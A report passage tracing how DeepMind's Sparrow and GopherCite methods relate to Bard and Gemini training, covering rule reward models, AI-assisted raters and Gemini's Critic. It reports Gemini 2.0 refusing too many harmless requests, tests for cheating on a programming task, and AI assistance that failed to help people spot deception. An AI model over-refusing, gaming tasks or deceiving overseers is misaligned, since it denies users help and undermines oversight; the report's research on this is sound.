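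Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested something closer to amplification. An AI split each question into smaller ones and proposed an answer to each. People answered the ones it was unsure about, and the AI combined the results. On questions where the AI had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy by 10 points on factual questions that needed a search and by 25 on long reading passages. It made no difference on three tests of spotting deception. The researchers suspect this is because the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. That is discouraging for oversight, since deception is one of the most important things for a supervisor to notice.

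Shi, Christ and colleagues followed this with 3,957 safety questions and 416 raters in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). One kind of help showed raters three possible answers with reasons, and the other split the question into smaller ones. The table gives the accuracy of the raters' most common answer. The unaided figures for questions the AI got wrong differ slightly because the researchers used a different AI model for each kind of help.

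| Help | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong | Questions the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 62.5% unaided, 61.7% with help | 36.7% unaided, 20.6% with help | 7.3 points higher with help |
| Smaller questions | 62.5% unaided, 64.5% with help | 36.2% unaided, 21.8% with help | 11.5 points higher with help |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. With smaller questions, one reason may be that the AI often left people little to do. It had already filled in 96 percent of the answers on one set of questions about culture. People also became worse at recognising unsafe plans, with accuracy falling from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with one kind of help and 84.9 percent with the other. Shi and colleagues caution that comparing these groups doesn't establish that the help caused the differences. They call showing evidence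 without the AI's opinion, which neither kind of help did, a promising place to start.

### A first step, or better data for RLHF?

On one reading, GopherCite and Sparrow were early work on scalable oversight. GopherCite produced quotes that a judge can rely on, which are necessary for a text debate, and Sparrow gave DeepMind experience with conversation. Some of the same people then worked on helping raters directly. Jain and colleagues credit Geoffrey Irving and Jonathan Uesato, who both co-wrote the Sparrow paper, with leading the thinking and research of Google DeepMind's Rater Assist team, and say that Uesato's engineering laid the foundations for their study. The study's co-authors include Vladimir Mikulik from GopherCite and Rory Greig from Sparrow.

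On the other reading, DeepMind had found a better way to collect data for ordinary RLHF. Clear rules give more consistent labels and make better use of each one, and quotes probably make some answers easier to check. A company with no interest in supervising superhuman AI would want these things too. DeepMind also did not show that either method let raters judge something they couldn't judge before.

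The 2022 results fit the second reading better. The first describes what the researchers hoped to do next, and Jain and colleagues' study shows that they pursued it. That study is also the best evidence that quotes can improve people's judgement, at least for less practised raters on sentences the AI was unsure about. A harder test is whether quotes still help when a model knows far more than its judge and has chosen the evidence itself.

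## Why did Google launch Bard and not Sparrow?

DeepMind thought Sparrow was too flawed to release, and was still working on it when OpenAI's ChatGPT put Google under pressure to release a chatbot quickly. Google already had its own conversational model, LaMDA, and built Bard on it. There seems to be no public account of anyone choosing between the two systems, so this explanation is based on statements from the time and the order of events.

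### DeepMind's plans for Sparrow

When DeepMind published Sparrow in September 2022, Geoffrey Irving told VentureBeat that the team had not deployed it because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He wouldn't guess whether it would end up in a general assistant or a specialised product, and said "We're not close to there."

Irving had a long list of things to do first, each of which would take more than a few weeks. Sparrow needed many more rules, probably a few general ones with detailed rules for particular cases under them. It had to work in other languages and dialects, and give the same answer in Spanish as in English. He also thought that people other than DeepMind's researchers should help decide the rules.

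OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, a profile of Demis Hassabis published on 12 January 2023, reported that DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow, a trial with a limited group of users, some time that year. According to the profile, DeepMind was taking its time to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources.

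That reason is a little odd, because the published Sparrow could already show evidence. Perhaps DeepMind wanted a more dependable version. It is unclear whether ChatGPT prompted the plan. Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, says the profile's author interviewed Hassabis a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The comparison with ChatGPT must have come after that interview, but the idea of a beta may not have.

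On 2 March 2023, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported that DeepMind still expected to release Sparrow more widely that year and was developing its ability to cite references. Hassabis accepted that "you have to respond to the current dynamics", but said that systems had been held back out of responsibility, not fear. Google had announced Bard by then, and DeepMind never opened Sparrow to the public.

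### Google's rush

Google had been cautious too. The Decoder's *Google may use Deepmind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor* pointed out that Google had a convincing chatbot, Meena, by 2020 but had not made a product from it, mainly because of safety concerns, according to Google. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, reported that executives also feared for the company's reputation and its search advertising business, worth more than $200 billion.

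Google launched Bard in response to ChatGPT. Its leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022 and announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft was due to unveil a version of its Bing search engine that used ChatGPT. SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* reports that Bard made a factual error in Google's promotional clip and that Google's market value fell by $100 billion.

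*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. It reports that Google asked staff to try Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 people saw the message.

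Google scored products on several measures before release. At a meeting in December, Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance, said some scores could be lower than usual. Child safety still had to reach 100 percent, but 80 or 85 percent might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

In March, two members of Gennai's team assessed the risks of Bard and recommended blocking its release. What happened next is in dispute:

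- People familiar with the matter told the New York Times, whose report Communications Today republished, that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said that she overruled the assessment.
- Gennai told the Times that reviewers of an experiment weren't supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, and that they had decided on a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.
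- Google told the Times that these debates were the reason it had released Bard only as a limited experiment. It told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority.

Both sides agree that the reviewers objected, that Gennai changed their document, and that the launch went ahead. They disagree about whether her changes made the document milder or more complete, and outsiders can't tell without seeing both versions. Either way, Google released Bard to the public with known flaws and called it an experiment, while DeepMind had given Sparrow's flaws as its reason for not deploying it.

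Google opened Bard to people in the US and the UK on 21 March 2023 (Hsiao and Collins, *Try Bard and share your feedback*). The Center for Countering Digital Hate soon found that Bard's guardrails were weak. It asked Bard for text on 100 false narratives about subjects such as vaccines, climate and the war in Ukraine (*Misinformation on Bard, Google’s new AI chat*). Bard produced text promoting 96 of them, and in 78 cases added nothing to correct the falsehood. We can't compare this with Sparrow's 8 percent, because the Center chose the narratives itself and counted results differently.

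### From Bard to Gemini

Alphabet merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, a month after Bard opened. DeepMind had run as a separate company since Google bought it in 2014, and had spent years asking Alphabet for a legal structure that would stop any single company from controlling its AI. Alphabet ended those talks in 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Time.

The merger was part of an effort to launch products faster. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a 2023 newspaper report based on interviews with 11 current and former employees, describes the merger alongside Google's lower bar for releasing experimental AI tools to small groups. The combined laboratory had little reason to launch a second chatbot in competition with Bard, which may be why the Sparrow beta disappeared.

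Google then switched Bard's model from LaMDA to PaLM 2 on 10 May 2023 and to Gemini Pro on 6 December. On 8 February 2024 it dropped the Bard name and launched the Gemini app, as Liedtke (2024) reported in *Google banishes Bard chatbot for AI rebrand as Gemini*. DeepMind's researchers could have influenced any version after the merger, but Google had designed and launched the original Bard while DeepMind was still a separate laboratory with its own chatbot.

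### How LaMDA chose an answer

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models with up to 137 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as Chinchilla. Google fine-tuned the models to write replies and to grade those replies.

The grading relied on labels from crowdworkers. Some held conversations with LaMDA, and others rated each of its replies. They judged quality by whether the reply made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting. "Me too" makes sense as an answer to "I love Eurovision", but it isn't specific, because it would fit many other remarks.

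For safety, Google collected 8,000 conversations. Some were ordinary, some touched on sensitive subjects, and in some the participants tried to provoke an unsafe reply. Three crowdworkers checked each reply against a list of safety objectives. The list covered many of the same topics as Sparrow's later rules, including financial advice, medical claims and stereotypes. A reply counted as safe only if at least two of the three crowdworkers cleared it on every objective. About one reply in seven failed.

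LaMDA uses what it learned from these labels each time it answers:

1. It writes several candidate replies.
2. It estimates the probability that each one is safe and discards any below a threshold.
3. It scores the rest for quality and shows the user the top one.

The quality score is

$$Q = 3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Suppose LaMDA drafts two replies to the user who asked what to do with a bonus from work. Reply A names a share to buy, and its three probabilities are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, so it scores 4.35. Reply B talks generally about saving and investing, and its probabilities are 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4, so it scores 3.95. Reply A has the higher quality score, but if LaMDA gives it only a 0.3 chance of being safe and the threshold is 0.8, the user never sees it.

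Unlike Sparrow's reranking formula, the threshold doesn't let an appealing reply outweigh a likely violation. But Google merged the ratings for all the safety objectives into a single label, so LaMDA had only one safety score, and Google could not be stricter about medical claims than about swearing. Thoppilan and colleagues call this "a key limitation" and ask for methods that treat objectives separately. They also found that most people who tried to provoke LaMDA found common problems but not rare ones. Sparrow, eight months later, had a separate score for each rule, and DeepMind asked testers to make it break one rule at a time, which is relevant to both problems.

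Google trained LaMDA without reinforcement learning. The closest step was a round of supervised fine-tuning, in which Google used its graders to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept the best 800,000 and trained LaMDA to write replies like those.

LaMDA also learned to look things up by imitating crowdworkers. They used a search system to research any factual claims in its draft replies, then rewrote the replies to fit what they found and added web addresses. When a user asked about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. That is very unlikely, since Miró's career was almost over before her first solo exhibitions. LaMDA ran two searches, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with a remark about her background in Japanese flower arrangement and a link to a gallery's website.

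LaMDA writes an answer from memory and then checks it, whereas GopherCite reads a page first and then writes a claim with a quote from that page. LaMDA gives the reader a web address but no quotation, so anyone who wants to verify the answer has to open the page and find the relevant passage. Crowdworkers found that known sources supported 73.2 percent of the LaMDA replies that made claims about the world. LaMDA gave web addresses in 65 percent of the cases that called for them.

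### What Google said about Bard

Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA. It often showed the user several drafts of an answer to choose from, and Google limited the length of conversations to keep them on topic. A "Google it" button under each answer suggested searches and opened Google Search in a new tab. Hsiao and Collins wrote that Google was using human feedback to improve Bard, and SecurityInfoWatch reported that the method was RLHF. Google gave few other technical details at the launch.

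Google described Bard most fully in an overview that it later rewrote for the Gemini app. Manyika and Hsiao's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, explains the steps in much the same way as the Bard version. The model drafts several responses and may use Google Search to do so. The system checks each draft for safety against Google's policy guidelines, ranks the drafts that pass by quality, and shows the best one. Training consists of supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF, with a reward model that learns from people's comparisons of responses.

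Like LaMDA, the system in the overview removes unsafe drafts and then ranks the others, which suggests that Google took its answer-selection method from LaMDA. Sparrow removes nothing and ranks every reply by a single combined score. If the method had come from Sparrow, we would expect some sign of a combined score.

Bard also had safeguards outside the model. Google's *Our responsible approach to building guardrails for generative AI* describes written policies on prohibited uses and classifiers that look for violations. If a classifier finds one in a user's request or the model's output, the product doesn't answer. According to *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI*, Google also tested Bard for replies that made it sound like a person, which Sparrow's rules addressed too.

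Bard gave less evidence for its claims than LaMDA had. Google's policy was that Bard would cite a web page only if it quoted from the page at length. Such citations credited the author of copied text, but they didn't help readers check what Bard said in its own words, which was most of its output. An early review in Search Engine Land found that it "rarely cites sources". Google had dropped a LaMDA feature that its own researchers had built separately from DeepMind's work.

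The most likely reason is that Google didn't see Bard as a way to look things up. The US Department of Justice has published an account of an internal meeting where an employee asked why search should be the first big use for models that "are not good at ensuring their text is fact-based". Jack Krawczyk, who led the Bard product, answered that "Bard is not search". He called it a creative companion, though he admitted that "we can't stop users from trying to use it like search". Evidence was central to Sparrow, which DeepMind had designed around factual questions, but optional for a creative companion.

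### Checking an answer after the fact

In September 2023 Google turned the "Google it" button into a feature called *double-check*. When the user clicks it, software searches the web for pages relevant to the statements in Bard's answer and highlights those statements in colour. Green means that Google Search found similar content, with a link to it. Orange means that it found either content that probably differs or nothing relevant. Google promoted the feature heavily to younger users. *How to Easily Fact-Check Google Bard Responses* (Harper, 2023) notes the emphasis on fact-checking when Bard opened to teenagers.

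Double-check has one advantage over GopherCite in that it can turn up a page that contradicts Bard, while GopherCite looks only for a quote that supports its own answer. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues later tested is similar to double-check in this respect.

Bard's check also has weaknesses that GopherCite avoids. It searches for pages after Bard has written its answer, so they don't show where the answer came from. A green highlight means that similar text exists on the web, as it often does for popular misconceptions. The user also has to ask for the check, while GopherCite always shows its quote.

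Manyika and Hsiao present double-check as a response to answers that contained invented information. By August 2026, the web version of the same text, Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, no longer included the sentence saying so, although it was still dated July 2024. Google can evidently edit these descriptions without marking the change, so they need to be used carefully as evidence.

### Grading Bard

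The table compares the main elements of GopherCite and Sparrow with what Google published about Bard and its overview.

| Element in GopherCite or Sparrow | Nearest thing in Bard | Already in LaMDA? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing several answers and showing the best | Several drafts, ranked by quality | Yes | Matching |
| Using search results to write an answer | Google Search, in the 2024 overview | Yes, to correct a draft | Matching |
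| RLHF with a reward model trained on comparisons | The same | No | Matching |
| Short written rules | Policy guidelines | Yes, as safety objectives | Similar only |
| A separate score for each rule | Nothing published | No | Not described |
| Testers who attack one rule at a time | Tests for replies that sound like a person | No, testers could provoke any unsafe reply | Similar only |
| An exact quote beside the answer | Citations for long quotations, and later double-check | Web addresses, without quotes | Similar only |
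| Declining to answer when the reward score is low | Refusals when a request or answer violates policy | No | Not described |

No entry in the table is graded "credited". The overview traces the Gemini app back to Google's Word2Vec paper of 2013, a conversational model of 2015, the Transformer of 2017 and Meena in 2020, but it mentions neither Sparrow nor GopherCite. Two of the three matching elements were in LaMDA before DeepMind published either system, and Bard ran on LaMDA, so those two most probably came from there. Google's account of Bard does not include rule-by-rule scoring, which was Sparrow's real novelty.

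The names on the papers fit this. Glaese and colleagues credit ten people with designing Sparrow's architecture, training, search and rule reward model, and none of them is among LaMDA's authors. But Thoppilan and colleagues cite a 2021 DeepMind survey of the risks of language models, and note that their safety objectives are consistent with it. Five of Sparrow's ten designers co-wrote that survey, and Manyika and Hsiao link to it in their section on the app's limitations. DeepMind's thinking about harms had therefore reached Google before Sparrow existed, through a survey that proposes no training method.

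RLHF is the only element Bard shares with Sparrow that LaMDA doesn't account for. Google must have added it to Bard in 2022 or early 2023, when DeepMind had just published two detailed accounts of how to do it. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also published accounts, and ChatGPT, which Google was trying to catch up with, used RLHF. Google therefore had good reason to adopt the method that winter even if nobody on the Bard team had read the Sparrow paper.

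## What of Sparrow's rules and reward models appears in Gemini's training?

By 2025 Gemini, like Sparrow, was trained on two scores, one for how much people prefer a reply and one for how well it meets written standards. Sparrow's second score came from a classifier trained on people's judgments about each rule, while Gemini's comes from a language model that uses a rubric, a written list of marking criteria. Google credits the Sparrow paper only for a test of bias.

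### Gemini 1.0 had a single reward model

Google's Gemini team published *Gemini* (2023) alongside the first models and revised it after Bard took the Gemini name. Post-training followed the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning, with prompts chosen to represent how people use the product. Experts wrote some example answers and a model generated others, which people sometimes revised. Raters compared answers to the same prompt or gave feedback on a single answer, and new ratings kept improving the reward model during reinforcement learning.

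DeepMind trained Sparrow in much the same way, but by late 2023 most chatbot developers were training their models that way. Google cites Anthropic's 2022 work for RLHF. It cites Anthropic and LaMDA on balancing safety against other aims, which was also one of Sparrow's main problems.

The Gemini team listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech and ungrounded medical advice, and gathered queries likely to provoke each one. Some queries came from policy experts and engineers who had seen the model fail, and others from language models prompted with the text of a policy. The team added raters' preferences between replies to these queries to the data for the overall reward model, whereas Sparrow had a separate model for its rules.

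A single reward model can still learn to penalize rule-breaking. If a user asks what to do with a bonus from work, and raters consistently prefer a general explanation to a reply that names a share to buy, the reward model will learn to score the share tip lower. But it returns only one number, and a low number could mean that the reply gave improper advice or just that it was dull. If Google later decided to allow share tips, it would have to find and replace the comparisons that had taught the model to penalize them. DeepMind could have removed the rule from Sparrow's average, though the preference model might still have scored share tips somewhat lower.

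Google did ask people to judge one requirement at a time when it tested how well Gemini handles complicated requests. Raters received a list of the separate instructions in each prompt and marked each one as followed or not. The best version followed 87.4 percent of the instructions but satisfied the whole list for only 54.1 percent of prompts, which is roughly what independent failures would produce if a typical prompt contained four or five instructions. The format resembles Sparrow's rule judgements, but users wrote the instructions, and Google describes the verdicts as a way to measure the model, not to train it.

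### Google's policies as "constitutions"

Google introduced written rules into Gemini's training during supervised fine-tuning, using a method it took from Anthropic. Anthropic published the method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022, three months after Sparrow. The "constitution" is a list of principles in ordinary English. The method starts with a model that people have trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm.

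Suppose someone asks this model to write a message that will frighten a former flatmate into repaying a debt. The first half of the method works like this:

1. The model answers, perhaps with a threatening draft.
2. The researchers pick a principle at random and ask the model to criticise its own answer by that principle.
3. The model rewrites the answer to fix the faults it found. The researchers repeat this and the previous step several times, with different principles.
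4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the final rewrites.

In the second half, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each question. Another model takes both answers and one principle, and estimates the probability that each answer fits the principle better. These estimates and human judgements of helpfulness train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People write the principles and judge helpfulness, but they don't label answers for harmfulness.

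In its "loosely inspired" version, Google replaced Anthropic's principles with variants of its own content policy and matched the text to the type of query instead of picking it at random. For a question about an election, for instance, the text encouraged the model to stay neutral. The model then revised its answers and chose between candidates, and Google used the results as examples for supervised fine-tuning. In Anthropic's method the model's choices also trained the reward model, but Google described no such use for Gemini 1.0.

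Matching the rule to the query is closer to Sparrow's method than choosing a rule at random, because Sparrow's testers also worked on one relevant rule at a time. But Sparrow relied on people to read the rules and judge whether a conversation broke them, while Google's recipe used a model for both.

Google's team also had the model reason step by step about the safety policies, so that it would learn general concepts instead of a long list of harmful examples. The team wanted to fix newly discovered problems quickly and have the fixes cover variations on them. Sparrow's rule classifier, by contrast, had learned mainly from examples.

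Safety training on text alone didn't work for harmful queries that combined text with an image, so the Gemini team had to build separate examples for those. It also asked experts in each region which topics mattered there, because hate speech in Japanese, for example, may target different groups from hate speech in American English. Geoffrey Irving had wanted Sparrow to give the same answer whatever the language, which is harder when the same rule covers different cases in each language.

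### Did Sparrow's rules return through Anthropic?

Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI cites Sparrow and notes that DeepMind's division of harmlessness into separate areas has something in common with a list of principles. It doesn't present Anthropic's method as an extension of DeepMind's.

In May 2023 Anthropic published the constitution of its chatbot Claude and attributed one group of principles to DeepMind's Sparrow rules. It had reworded the rules as instructions for choosing between two replies. One was to prefer the reply with fewer stereotypes, and others covered medical advice and claims to have a human life history. The constitution also drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Sparrow's rules therefore helped to train a competitor's chatbot in 2023, when there was still no public evidence that Google had used them to train its own.

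Google could have got Sparrow's rules back this way, but it probably didn't. It cites the December 2022 paper, which came out before Claude's constitution, and it replaced Anthropic's principles with its own policies. The procedure it took from Anthropic did not come from Sparrow.

Google could learn about Sparrow from its own staff, without relying on Anthropic. The *Gemini* report lists Amelia Glaese, the first author of the Sparrow paper, as the lead for human data. Maja Trebacz and Martin Chadwick, who both worked on GopherCite and Sparrow, are among the core contributors. Glaese's role is the best evidence that Sparrow's lessons about raters were available to the Gemini team. But it doesn't show whether Gemini's raters saw one rule at a time, and Google hasn't published their instructions.

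### The bias test that Google credits

In the main text of the Gemini report, Google cites the Sparrow paper once, for its way of measuring stereotypes. The team ran Gemini on Winogender, Winobias and BBQ with "the same setup" and used Sparrow's bias score. Gemini's average score on BBQ stayed close to zero, which suggests no overall bias.

That result is less informative than it looks, because the bias score on BBQ's ambiguous questions can't exceed the share of them on which the model guesses. Google found that its models quickly reached about 99 percent accuracy on most of these tests. If that was true of the ambiguous questions, the bias score could be at most 0.01, even if every guess followed a stereotype. Sparrow guessed far more often, so its score could have been as high as 0.35.

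The near-zero score therefore fits a model that, unlike Sparrow, rarely guesses, but we can learn little from it about the guesses the model still makes. Google's team drew a similar conclusion and called for tests that go beyond binary gender and common stereotypes.

This is the clearest documented link between the two systems, so the element is *credited*. But it is a check on a finished model, using questions that other researchers had written, and Google doesn't describe using the score as a training signal. Google also cites GopherCite once, as an example of answering with fine-grained citations, and cites the 2021 DeepMind survey of language model risks in explaining how it assessed Gemini's potential harms.

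### From 23 rules to six policies

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists six kinds of content that Gemini must not produce, and adds two positive aims: to help the user and to assume good intent. The table compares some of Sparrow's rules with the nearest item on that list.

| Subject of Sparrow's rule | Nearest item for Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|
| Threats | Harassment, such as encouraging violence against people |
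| Hateful statements | Hate speech, such as dehumanising members of protected groups |
| Medical advice | Medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus |
| Financial advice | None |
| Claims to have feelings or a human identity | None |
| Answering the user's question | Help the user, and refuse only if no acceptable answer exists |

Google's list is a summary, so Gemini may well have more detailed rules that Google hasn't published. The first Gemini report had about 20 harm types. But the summary does show a different kind of rule from Sparrow's. Sparrow was not supposed to offer medical advice at all, and any careful reader can tell whether a reply does. Gemini may offer it if the advice agrees with the medical consensus, so a rater has to know that consensus, or look it up, to judge the reply. The new rule makes the chatbot more useful, but it again requires people to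 judge things they may not know, which Sparrow's narrow rules had avoided.

Google handled financial and legal advice differently. In the Gemini app's privacy policy, it told people not to rely on the app's replies as medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. This leaves the user with a responsibility that Sparrow's rules had put on the chatbot.

### The Data Reward Model and the Critic

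Google calls the last stage of Gemini 2.5's safety training "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback". A *Data Reward Model* learns from people's preferences between candidate answers, as in ordinary RLHF. A *Critic*, a prompted language model, grades answers against rubrics the developers wrote in advance. The reward combines the two.

The table compares the four models that supply the scores.

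| | Sparrow's preference reward model | Gemini's Data Reward Model | Sparrow's rule reward model | Gemini's Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | A reply, with its evidence if it has any | An answer to a prompt | A conversation | An answer |
| What it judges by | Preferences learned in training | Preferences learned in training | One written rule and what raters had said about it | A written rubric |
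| Human data | Choices between replies, and verdicts on whether evidence supported them | Comparisons of answers | More than 14,000 conversations with verdicts on a rule | None needed for the grading |
| How to add a standard | Collect new comparisons | Collect new comparisons | Write a rule and have people test it | Rewrite the rubric |

Sparrow's preference model and Gemini's Data Reward Model do nearly the same job. The main known difference is that DeepMind also trained Sparrow's to predict whether evidence supported a reply, and Google doesn't mention this in its description of the Data Reward Model.

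The other two models, Sparrow's classifier and a Critic, both apply written standards but interpret them using different sources. Suppose each has to judge whether it is financial advice to tell the user with the bonus, "Many people in your position put it in an index fund." Sparrow's classifier would draw on hundreds of conversations in which people had decided similar cases, and would probably return a middling probability if those people had disagreed. A Critic has only the wording of the rubric and what its underlying model had already learned about such words. It will give a grade even if the case is doubtful, and nobody may notice the doubt unless a person checks.

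The Critic's developers can change a rubric and test it without collecting data or retraining the grader, whereas Sparrow would have needed a lot of data to cover hundreds of rules. The Critic also spares raters from reading upsetting material.

Google gives up the direct link between each rule and a set of human judgments. In Sparrow, DeepMind used those judgments both to train the classifier and to test it. Google's description of the Critic includes no figure for how often it agrees with people, though the company may well measure this internally.

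Google's safety evaluations give some evidence of how automated graders can go wrong. The *Gemini 2.5* team manually reviewed answers that its automated tests had counted as failures, and found that the great majority were either false alarms or not egregious. These tests evaluated the finished model, not the Critic's grades, but a Critic that made similar mistakes would penalise acceptable answers throughout training.

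Google also doesn't explain how a broken rule affects the reward. It doesn't say how many criteria a rubric contains or whether the Critic considers them one at a time, which made a large difference to the AI judges that Liao and colleagues tested. It doesn't say how it weighs the two scores either, so we don't know whether an attractive answer can outweigh a violation, as it could in Sparrow.

At least two other methods resemble the Critic more closely than Sparrow's classifier does. Constitutional AI already had a prompted model judge answers by written principles, although Anthropic used its choices to train a reward model. OpenAI's rule-based rewards also used a language model as the grader and combined its grades with an ordinary reward model. Google cites no source for pairing the Data Reward Model with the Critic where it describes them. The overall structure *matches* Sparrow's, since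 both add a score for written standards to a score for human preference, but the Critic itself is *similar only*.

### Helpfulness against safety, again

The Gemini team faced the same trade-off as the Sparrow team. Gemini 2.0 broke the safety policies less often than Gemini 1.5 but refused too many harmless requests, so for Gemini 2.5 the team focused on reducing refusals. The table compares two smaller models with Gemini 1.5 Flash on Google's automated tests.

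| Change from Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | down 12.7% | down 8.2% |
| Policy violations, images with text | up 5.2% | up 6.4% |
| Helpfulness and following instructions | down 13.2% | up 13.6% |

On English text, Gemini 2.5 lost about a third of the earlier improvement in safety and became much more helpful. Google found nothing egregious among the additional failures on images. Training with both human preferences and a Critic may have helped, but Google changed many things between these models and, unlike DeepMind with Sparrow, published no test of what each part of the reward contributed.

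Safety rewards also make up a smaller part of Gemini's training than of Sparrow's. The Gemini team increased the computing power for reinforcement learning and put more emphasis on *verifiable rewards*, which are based on results that software can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Sparrow's programmed rewards covered only simple properties, like whether a message was valid and short enough.

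### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google has published much less about the training of later models. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists three broad kinds of post-training data, which Google (2026) repeated in a public summary of Gemini's training data. The card also says that the reinforcement learning could draw on multi-step reasoning problems, including theorem proving. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its safety policies.

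"Human-preference data" suggests that Gemini still has something like the Data Reward Model. "Reinforcement learning data" could include prompts for a Critic but could just as well mean mathematics problems with known answers. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) confirms that Google uses both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make models follow its content policies, but it doesn't describe the reward. These documents don't show whether Gemini's training still uses the Critic.

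Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes model training too briefly to include a rubric or rater instructions, which DeepMind published for its 2022 systems. The rest of that chapter covers protections around the model, including safeguards that operate while it runs, account monitoring after launch and a programme that gives trusted users special access.

Google's security concerns about its training data, which it raised with Stanford CRFM, might also apply to rubrics, since an attacker who knew exactly what the Critic penalised could look for gaps. DeepMind could publish all of Sparrow's rules partly because it had no public product to protect.

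### ShieldGemma reads a rule as Sparrow did

Like Sparrow, the system around Gemini 1.0 ranked responses. It also filtered them, and Google still puts safety filters around its models. It has not published the design of the Gemini app's filters, but in July 2024 it released ShieldGemma, a set of safety classifiers built on Gemma, its family of models that anyone can download.

ShieldGemma works much like Sparrow's rule reward model. Its input contains the text to check, a written policy and a question asking whether the text violates that policy. The score depends on how likely the model is to answer "Yes" rather than "No", so if "Yes" is four times as likely, the score is 0.8. People labelled its training examples. Google generated much of the text in them with language models, whereas Sparrow's examples came from people's conversations with the chatbot.

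ShieldGemma is the closest thing to Sparrow's rule-conditional classifier that Google has published, but it doesn't show that Gemini's training uses one. Google offers it to developers as a filter, and it covers a few broad harms, such as harassment and dangerous content, rather than Sparrow's 23 narrow rules. It's also uncertain whether the design came from Sparrow. Meta had already released Llama Guard in December 2023, which also reads a written safety policy along with a conversation, and Google compared ShieldGemma with it.

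### Do the rewards make Gemini safe?

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, reports that reinforcement learning adds little to Gemini's safety, so even a complete description of Gemini's reward might not explain its behaviour. The researchers studied Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They tested the models for unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task, gave them moral dilemmas, and compared their responses to 50,000 real user prompts.

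If this is right, the most influential stage of Gemini's safety training after pretraining is the one where Google describes a recipe inspired by Anthropic, not the one that uses the Data Reward Model and the Critic.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, a model that has already been through reinforcement learning can write or revise the supervised examples, so they may carry the influence of earlier reward models. Second, Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, as one reader of the post suggested, in which case the result wouldn't show what reinforcement learning can achieve. The experiment can't rule this out, because it compared Gemini only with itself.

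### Grading Gemini's training

The grades below are based on the Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 reports, with ShieldGemma noted where relevant. A *matching* grade is weak evidence that a practice came from Sparrow, because Anthropic or OpenAI had published something comparable in every case.

| Element in Sparrow | Nearest thing in Google's documents | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on people's comparisons | Reward model in 1.0, Data Reward Model in 2.5 | Matching |
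| Hostile prompts in reinforcement learning, some written by a model | Harmful queries in 1.0 and 2.5, from people and from models | Matching |
| Reward that adds a score for written rules to a preference score | Data Reward Model and Critic in 2.5 | Matching |
| Short written rules as a standard for training | Policies as "constitutions" in 1.0, rubrics in 2.5 | Similar only |
| Fine-tuning on conversations in which the chatbot behaved well | Revised answers to harmful queries in 1.0 and 2.5 | Similar only |
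| Rule scores that help choose which reply to show | Filtering and ranking around the model in 1.0 | Similar only |
| Classifier that learned each rule from people's verdicts | Nothing for Gemini, though ShieldGemma learned from human labels | Not described |
| One classifier that reads the rule as text | Nothing for Gemini, though ShieldGemma works this way | Not described |
| Published formula for weighing rules against preference | Only that 2.5 combines the two scores | Not described |
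| Bias score on Winogender, Winobias and BBQ | The same tests and score in 1.0, with a citation | Credited |

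## Does Gemini's testing still probe rule by rule?

Each of Sparrow's human testers tried to make it break one rule, then judged whether it had. Google now uses Gemini models for much of this testing and judging, and the written policies they work from are mostly broader than Sparrow's rules. Google DeepMind has also run a study in which each human tester tried to make a model break a single rule, but it did not name the model.

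### One model questions another

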